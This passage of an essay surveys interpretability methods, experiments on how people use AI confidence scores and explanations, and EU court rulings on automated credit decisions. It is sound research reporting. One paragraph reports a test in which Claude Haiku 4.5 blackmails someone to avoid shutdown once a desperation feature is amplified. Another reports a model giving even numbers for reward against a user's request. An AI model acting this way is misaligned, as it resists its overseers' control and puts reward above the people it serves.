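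When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of those neurons are now easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but did not mix unrelated things.

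The figures for language models have changed just as much. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to a companion post from Goodfire, summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one kind of model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

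However, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and the 90% could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what billions of weights do with the results.

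The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but someone else could count two. They would agree on which texts activate the neuron, so looking at more texts would not settle the disagreement.

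Another neuron, for the *Titanic*, had seemed to respond to unrelated things until closer study showed that it often detected that the next word was "boat". It had appeared ambiguous because the tool examined only the preceding words and so missed this evidence. Researchers could check for missing evidence about the V shape by showing InceptionV1 many V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

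### Two features for "green"

Both approaches produce a list of neurons or features that need labels. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the output words it directly makes more likely. A person or a language model then writes a short description. People can't label millions of features by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels.

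A common way to score a label is to give it to a language model with a mixture of texts and ask which texts activated the feature. Suppose 10 of 20 texts did. If the model identifies nine of them and wrongly picks one other text, it gets 18 of the 20 right, and the label scores 90%. This score only measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, and the feature may still affect the output in unexpected ways.

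In an experiment reported in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers asked a language model what colour grass is. Two internal features were active. By the usual evidence, both were about green, since similar texts activated them and both made green-related words more likely. When the researchers suppressed one, the model answered "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

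The researchers then looked at which later features each one affected. The feature that had changed the answer fed into features for naming colours in several languages. The one that had not changed it fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. They reasoned that if this second feature represented green in hex codes, suppressing it should affect answers about the hex code for green. When they suppressed it and asked for that code, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This is a good way to interpret a feature because the new interpretation led to a prediction that could have failed.

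To test whether later connections help in general, the researchers assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers recorded where it placed that feature on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), where guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right one |
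|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes likelier | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard information, Claude did little better than guessing. The ten groups are a small sample and contained only lookalikes, so the result doesn't show how often labels are wrong in general. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

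But confusing two similar features can have serious consequences. The same researchers examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Haiku normally refuses, but it resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened one of the features. Strengthening the others had no effect. Judging by their later connections, the others were about discussing desperation rather than acting on it, so an auditor who monitored one of them would have been watching the wrong feature.

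Labels for groups of features can be even less precise. Morreale and colleagues examined a group that Anthropic researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan" in an earlier study. Some of its features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to the basketball player. The connection to air conditioners may be Jordan's Air Jordan shoes, but a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know that the group included such features.

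### Over 45,000 accounts of one small network

Better tools might eventually fix all these labels. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether that would leave a single correct account, using networks small enough to check a very large number of candidates.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could compute "A or B" and "A and B" separately, then check that the first is true and the second is false. It could also check for "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true. Only the second method's intermediate steps distinguish which input is on.

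In one of two searches, the researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else has been removed. They found 85 that were never wrong. Then they tried to label every neuron in each circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", keeping only labels consistent with the preceding neurons. Each circuit could be labeled in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543.

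In the other search, the researchers started with two possible methods and looked for places in the network that might be carrying them out. For this stricter test, they ran the network on two different inputs, copied the activation that supposedly stored, for example, "A or B" from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network were using that method. They found 159 placements that passed every such test, including some for each method. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 accounts of a network with six hidden neurons, and most of them contradict one another.

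It may be hard to see how one neuron could support two labels. Suppose a neuron simply counts how many inputs are on:

| Inputs on | Activation | "On" means above 0.5 | "On" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | off | off |
| A only | 1 | on | off |
| B only | 1 | on | off |
| Both | 2 | on | on |

Setting the threshold at 0.5 gives the neuron the label "A or B", while setting it at 1.5 gives "A and B". Both labels fit, and either may remain valid if the rest of the circuit can be interpreted consistently with it. But "counts the inputs" describes the neuron better than either. Méloux and colleagues allowed only labels with two values, which ruled this description out. At least some of the disagreement between accounts may come from this restriction.

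Redundancy is another likely source of ambiguity. A network may contain several circuits that can each produce the right answer alone, so explanations that describe different circuits don't necessarily contradict each other. To find out which circuits the network depends on, researchers would have to disable each one in the intact network and check how the output changes. Méloux and colleagues mention newer standards along these lines, which also require evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference.

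The circuit search found more explanations in larger networks, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, presumably because the network then had less capacity to spare. Large language models are much bigger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect would be larger in them. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

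### Translating activations into text

In a newer approach, a language model describes its activations in ordinary sentences instead of listing features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model. The first writes a few short paragraphs about the activations at a particular point in a text, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs alone. Because nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, researchers can't check a description directly, so they measure the accuracy of the reconstruction instead (Anthropic, *natural language autoencoders*).

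They measure it as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the real list of activations, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed one, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code in which words don't mean what they appear to mean. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

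The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

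That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the model's instructions, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description, changing "rewarded" to "penalised". The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations was less effective. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this result is fairly good evidence that the description had captured how the model represented the reward.

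The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, trust repeated claims more and look for confirmation elsewhere.

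A description can work well as a hypothesis to check against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and confirmed this when they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not.

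The team could measure only false claims about the text, which anyone can read. There is no independent record for checking a description's claim that the model suspects a test. The researchers could only confirm that such claims become more common when a test looks artificial and less common when it looks realistic, and they did so.

Other tools have different weaknesses. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, but the list can include spurious words. A newer version, in the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, works better partly because it filters these out.

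In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring. The need for such tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

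### Whether the meaning is already there

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can uncover. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity in its training data, much as someone who knows a pendulum's equation can predict its position without a table of measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of its learned structures the "ur-explanation". They hold that each model has only one, though it need not be interesting, since the model may have memorised answers or rely on a jumble of rules of thumb.

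This gives them a strict definition of a faithful explanation. The explanation must produce the same outputs as the model, and its intermediate steps must match the model's activations, layer by layer. They compare a model without such an explanation to an oracle, which people can believe only because of its track record. A calibrated confidence score summarizes a track record, so on their view, too, it doesn't explain the content of the prediction.

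Morreale and colleagues take the opposite view, that meaning emerges from the interaction of the model, the tool and the reader. They draw on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who starts from experiments in which light behaves like a wave or a particle depending on how somebody measures it. They argue that a tool for explaining a network likewise helps produce what it shows. They also cite the philosopher Beatrice Fazi, who doubts that human and machine abstractions share a common measure. If Fazi is right, opening the black box may reveal nothing that people could put into words.

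The experiments with sparse autoencoders support Morreale and colleagues, at least about the lists of features. If "Einstein" is a single feature in one autoencoder but splits into three when researchers train another autoencoder on the first one's features, then the choice of autoencoder partly determines what counts as one feature. Likewise, the counting neuron's label depends on where somebody sets the cutoff.

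The interventions support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view. The hex-code feature changed the answer when the researchers predicted it would, and would have done so under any name. The edited descriptions changed the rhyme and the choice of number. These results are hard to reconcile with Fazi's stronger suggestion, because people described a pattern in words and used the description to predict or change what the model did. Barad's comparison is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because although the way light is measured determines which pattern appears, anyone who repeats the measurement gets the same pattern.

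The thousands of accounts of one small network are a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that there is only one ur-explanation. They could reply that most of those accounts fail their definition, because each leaves out part of the network or ignores the exact size of its activations. That seems right, but an account that left out nothing would be close to a list of every weight and activation. Such a list is unique, but nobody can take it in, which is the difficulty Erasmus and colleagues described. A usable explanation has to leave something out, and there are many ways to do that.

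Most of the ambiguity found in these experiments, unlike that of a poem, can be resolved by more evidence or by calculation. More evidence settled the question for the *Titanic* neuron and the two features for "green". For the small networks, all the weights were known, but the accounts still make different claims about what would happen if a given neuron failed. Anyone with the weights can calculate what would happen and reject the accounts that get it wrong. Accounts that agree on all such questions differ only in wording or level of detail.

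The remaining ambiguity is closer to that of the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself". Two people can know everything the neuron responds to and everything it affects, and still disagree about whether it represents one concept or two. This gives Dobson's broad claim modest support, because a complete explanation would not settle their disagreement. But whether they need to settle it depends largely on what they want the label for. An engineer who needs to know when the neuron will be active can use either description. A linguist who wants to know whether the network treats an abbreviation and the full phrase as the same idea would have to argue for one of them.

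## Experiments with people who are shown scores and explanations

An engineer may need to know what a neuron represents, but most people who see a model's output have a decision to make. Experiments can show whether scores and explanations help them decide.

### Guessing incomes with a model's help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early experiment with 72 people recruited online. Each participant read 40 profiles from the 1994 US census, which listed facts such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. After each guess, they could keep their own answer or take the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a figure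 the researchers had checked and found well calibrated.

Participants who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer more often than those who did not, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues call the adjustment to the scores trust calibration, meaning that people trust the model more in the cases where it deserves more trust. But the final answers were no more accurate with scores than without them.

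The likely reason is that people and the model found the same profiles difficult. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model did better at every level of confidence, even when it was barely more than 50% confident. A participant who knew this could have followed the model every time and ignored the score.

A score can improve joint accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on cases that the score picks out. Suppose a model is right about 95% of its high-scoring cases and 55% of its low-scoring ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A person who follows the model only when its score is high would raise the total to 82.5% if they are right about 70% of the low-scoring cases, but lower it to 72.5% if they are right about half of them.

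Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations by showing nine people a bar chart of Shapley values for each prediction. They compared this group with nine people who had seen only the prediction and nine who had seen the prediction and the score. The charts had no detectable effect on when people followed the model or on accuracy. With nine people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

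In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between showing and not showing scores, with 94 people, 20 profiles and a model that was right about 15 of them. Showing the scores again made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw them followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, perhaps because the scores reminded them that the model was uncertain.

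These two errors are called over-reliance and under-reliance. Ma and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's final answer was also wrong. When there are only two possible answers, someone who never looked at the advice but happened to make the same mistakes would count as over-reliant.

Ma and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their own guesses. People whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy made more errors of both kinds. Some of this link is built into the measures, because a person who guesses badly but confidently will score poorly on all of them. A later experiment in the same paper provides better evidence, since helping people calibrate their confidence reduced under-reliance and improved their accuracy, although it did not reduce over-reliance.

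### What people do and what they say

A perfectly calibrated score may still mislead people if they misread probabilities. Nizri and colleagues tested this with forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's prediction and could change their rating. After every case they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

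Calibrating the scores barely changed people's behaviour. For rain, calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's ratings followed the calibrated scores only marginally more closely than the original ones. For loans, the ratings followed the calibrated scores slightly less closely.

The researchers then adjusted the scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

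$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71 for Americans. At that value, a stated 80% feels like about 68%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%, so the program has to display more than 90% to make someone act as if the chance were 80%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the calibrated scores adjusted in this way significantly more closely than the unadjusted ones.

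The adjusted scores are no longer calibrated, since events scored above 90% happen only 80% of the time. The adjustment works because its errors offset people's misreading of the scores. Closer agreement with a model does not necessarily mean better decisions, and the rain experiment had no correct answer about when to cancel. Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the original, calibrated and adjusted scores, so asking only about trust would have missed the change in what they did.

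Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, used ratings of satisfaction, trust and mistrust. They asked 196 people to imagine running a company and assessing programs that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only "numeric" explanations, which gave each program's overall accuracy, not its confidence in particular cases. The other group also saw a map of the digits that each program found uncertain, with examples. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper reports significantly more mistrust in the group that saw the map, but the *p*-value is 0.070, above the usual 0.05 threshold that the researchers had adopted.

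The people who saw the map used it in different ways. Of the 85 who said what they based their judgement on, 36 had looked at how many digits the program classified with uncertainty, and 29 at whether those digits really were hard to read. The second approach is closer to assessing the program's reasons, while someone who only counts uncertain digits is using the map as another score.

### Trivia teams with two AI partners

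Experts working on questions they care about may use scores and explanations differently from paid volunteers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, with 16 AI agents available as partners. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

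The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have reached only 77.6%, so the people added something the agents lacked. Zhang and colleagues had looked for this improvement but did not find it. The questions help explain the difference between the two results, because their writers designed them so that people and AI would find different ones hard.

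Confidence scores contributed little to this success. When a team disagreed with its agents, going by the scores was hardly better than chance. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The agents came from different builders, so their scores were not on the same scale.

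One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Agreement with or between the agents accounted for 54.8%, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3% of the time, but there were too few for this figure to be precise.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may have been better at answering, or the questions may have been easier. Players were also drawn to superficial features such as quotations, whose presence was among the best predictors of which explanation a team would choose. The best predictor of whether the agent was right was how well it had understood the question.

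### Small average gains and conflicting results

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. On average, people who had a model's predictions and explanations did better than people without help. Across 7,706 participants, people who had both did only slightly better than people who had the predictions alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. Results did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples.

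Haag compared AI support with and without explanations, so the results don't show how explanations compare with confidence scores specifically. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes one experiment that compared the two. People working with the model did better than the model alone, but explanations of individual predictions were not significantly more helpful than confidence scores.

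Studies conflict partly because the model's advantage over people varies. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations did improve people's accuracy. The model was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people, so participants would do better by following it more often. The explanations led them to do so whether the model was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

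Expertise changes which mistakes people make. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of educational tutoring, cites earlier work in which people with less expertise were more prone to over-reliance. The trivia experts were more prone to under-reliance. They failed to take up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped, but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7%. Being good at trivia didn't make a team good at using AI. The teams in the middle best balanced trust and skepticism, while one of the strongest often ignored good advice.

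The task matters too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. It also presents the prediction and the explanation in separate stages so that researchers can see what each one changes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) attributes many of the field's contradictions to poorly described tasks, missing context and too little testing with the intended users.

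Results also conflict because programs present the score differently. Zhang and colleagues expressed it as a frequency, while Nizri and colleagues changed the number itself. Nizri and colleagues also cite a study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's accuracy. When scores appear useless in an experiment, the reason may only be that people misread the version they were shown.

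### Relying on a score without understanding the model

All these results concern reliance, satisfaction or trust, and good reliance doesn't require any understanding of the model.

In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, half of the participants had to choose whether to use the model's prediction without knowing what it was, let alone why the model had made it. Like the other participants, they used it more often when the model's confidence was high, and their trust was just as well calibrated. The experiment therefore can't count against Dobson's narrow claim about confidence scores, since it shows people using a score sensibly when they had almost nothing else to go on.

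A person may also understand a model quite well and still rely on it badly, for example by being too sure of their own answer.

### Asking people to predict the model

A more direct test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input.

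Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation with 200 people. Participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. A line was A if it had a peak in one particular stretch and B if it had a valley there. That stretch moved from line to line, and the rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size. Colours showed which stretch mattered, as a feature attribution would. There was no real model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation and could shift the colours to make it less accurate.

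Each participant practised on 20 lines, with feedback, and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap between the colours and the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown explanations that were 70% correct did hardly better than guessing, and the comparison between 85% and 100% correct explanations was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, many people stayed near chance. An accurate attribution marked where to look, but people still had to work out what they were looking for.

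Of the 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right with perfect explanations, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a different pattern and two described none. Some of the others may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, since wavy lines are hard to describe. Others may have learned to respond to the shape under the colours without forming a correct idea of what separated A from B. One written question can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the result is a good reason not to treat successful prediction as complete understanding.

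People's own reports of understanding were even less reliable. In the group shown the least accurate explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group's predictions were close to chance.

Explanations in words can create the same false impression. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) report a counterfactual simulation experiment in which 28 people read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. In a second phase, participants also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and Roth give an example of a persuasive detail that led one participant to a wrong prediction. An explanation had compared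 mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so the participant expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous.

The same study also used language models in place of people, and the models' accuracy improved much more. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and a stronger one about 15. On the questions that people had answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that language models used as stand-ins can also bypass the explanations altogether. Experiments without human participants are cheaper, but they don't show what an explanation does for a human reader.

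Another way to test understanding is to see whether people can find a model's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a model that was explainable by design but made systematic errors, and one of two kinds of help in understanding it. They propose separate measures of prediction accuracy, understanding of the model and ability to identify its errors. Both groups did significantly better than the model, and neither kind of help proved better than the other. The results are preliminary and the sample is small, but the design makes it harder to mistake following the model's predictions for understanding the model.

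### What a test of interpretation would measure

None of these experiments tests interpretation in Dobson's sense. In the task with the wavy lines, only one rule was correct. A test of interpretation would need material with more than one defensible reading, and would have to measure whether people notice the alternatives, support one with evidence and recognise when the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

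Researchers could fairly easily test whether feature attributions help people work out what a classifier might have learned. They could train a dog classifier on photographs in which every Samoyed has white fur and stands on snow, then show some people only its scores and others both its scores and its feature attributions. Participants would list what the classifier might have learned and choose a new photograph to help tell those possibilities apart, such as one of a Samoyed dyed brown. The researchers could then check whether the chosen photograph was suitable for doing so.

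When the colours were in the wrong place, participants in Baer and colleagues' study could accurately describe the highlighted feature and still be marked wrong, because that feature did not separate A from B. This scoring suited the study's purpose, but a test of interpretation should give more credit for a sound reading of misleading evidence than for a lucky guess.

The question of whether "Samoyed" and "white wolf" are sensible categories has no established correct answer. Judges could grade people's arguments as examiners grade essays, without knowing which display each person had seen, but they would often disagree. Baer and colleagues' two coders initially agreed on only 173 of 200 short answers, even though they knew the correct rule.

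### If the score is good enough

For routine decisions with quick feedback, scores that lead to good choices seem to be enough, even if the model isn't interpretable. Someone planning a picnic can use a well-calibrated forecast without knowing any meteorology, and the participants in the rain experiment saw no weather data. Explanations also take time to read and can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

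The case for showing only a score depends on scores leading to good decisions, which the experiments support only weakly. Calibrated scores did not improve accuracy in either income study. But explanations also add little to average accuracy, so anyone who wants more than a score needs a reason other than average accuracy.

An explanation can help people predict a model's mistakes when conditions change. If a classifier labels huskies as wolves because it has learned to look for snow, its scores can be well calibrated as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones. Someone who knows about the snow can predict that the classifier will fail on a husky in winter or a wolf on grass, but with only the scores they would have to wait for the mistakes. The income and loan experiments could not have detected this advantage because they drew their test cases from the same records as the training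 data, which favours the score.

The objection also covers only the person making the decision. In the loan experiment, participants played bank officers, and a reliable estimate that a borrower had a 30% chance of repaying would have been useful to them. Nobody played the borrower, who would have wanted reasons as well.

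## Automated decisions about people: court rulings and the case for humanistic understanding

Borrowers have gone to court to find out how their credit scores were produced. In the European Union, they rely on the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits companies and public bodies from leaving a decision entirely to software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Article 15 gives people who face such a decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has applied both articles to credit scores.

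### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells information about how creditworthy people are. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate, for example, the probability that the person will repay a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to name the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and added that its clients made the decisions.

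OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

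The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ might then have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because banks generally don't have the necessary information.

The ruling does not cover lenders who treat a score as one consideration among several. The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, since the Wiesbaden court still had to examine whether German law authorised it. But the case illustrates Dobson's narrow claim that a score does not make a model interpretable, because OQ had her score and an outline of the method and still could not tell which facts about her had lowered it.

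### What a refused customer must learn

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The agency provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough.

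CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

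The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check. According to the information CK had received, her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal apparently showed that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. If so, the agency's explanation was not faithful to the calculation it was supposed to explain.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. Legal scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained such a right. According to the judges, the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard,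 because most people could not follow it.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the contrastive explanation that Miller recommends, and is hard for feature attributions to provide. Shapley values, for example, can be the same whether a bank requires both a job and a guarantor or accepts either one.

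Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are solely automated, which leaves out much of the software that assists people. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out that in court the right would apply only to a "robot judge", while most systems in development support human judges. Sweden uses one such system to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot uses language models to help judges write criminal verdicts.

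Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers such assistance. A person affected by a decision can ask what role the AI system played and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. The right applies to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, the organisation that uses the system, not its maker, must provide the explanation, and systems that keep critical infrastructure safe are exempt.

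It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Leaseurope (2026), which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and is not on the amended list of exceptions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 should apply.

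But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. They also include the one that requires makers to give customers the information they need to use a system properly. A bank that bought its software might therefore have to explain a decision to an applicant before the maker has to give the bank the information it needs to do so.

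### Causes and justifications

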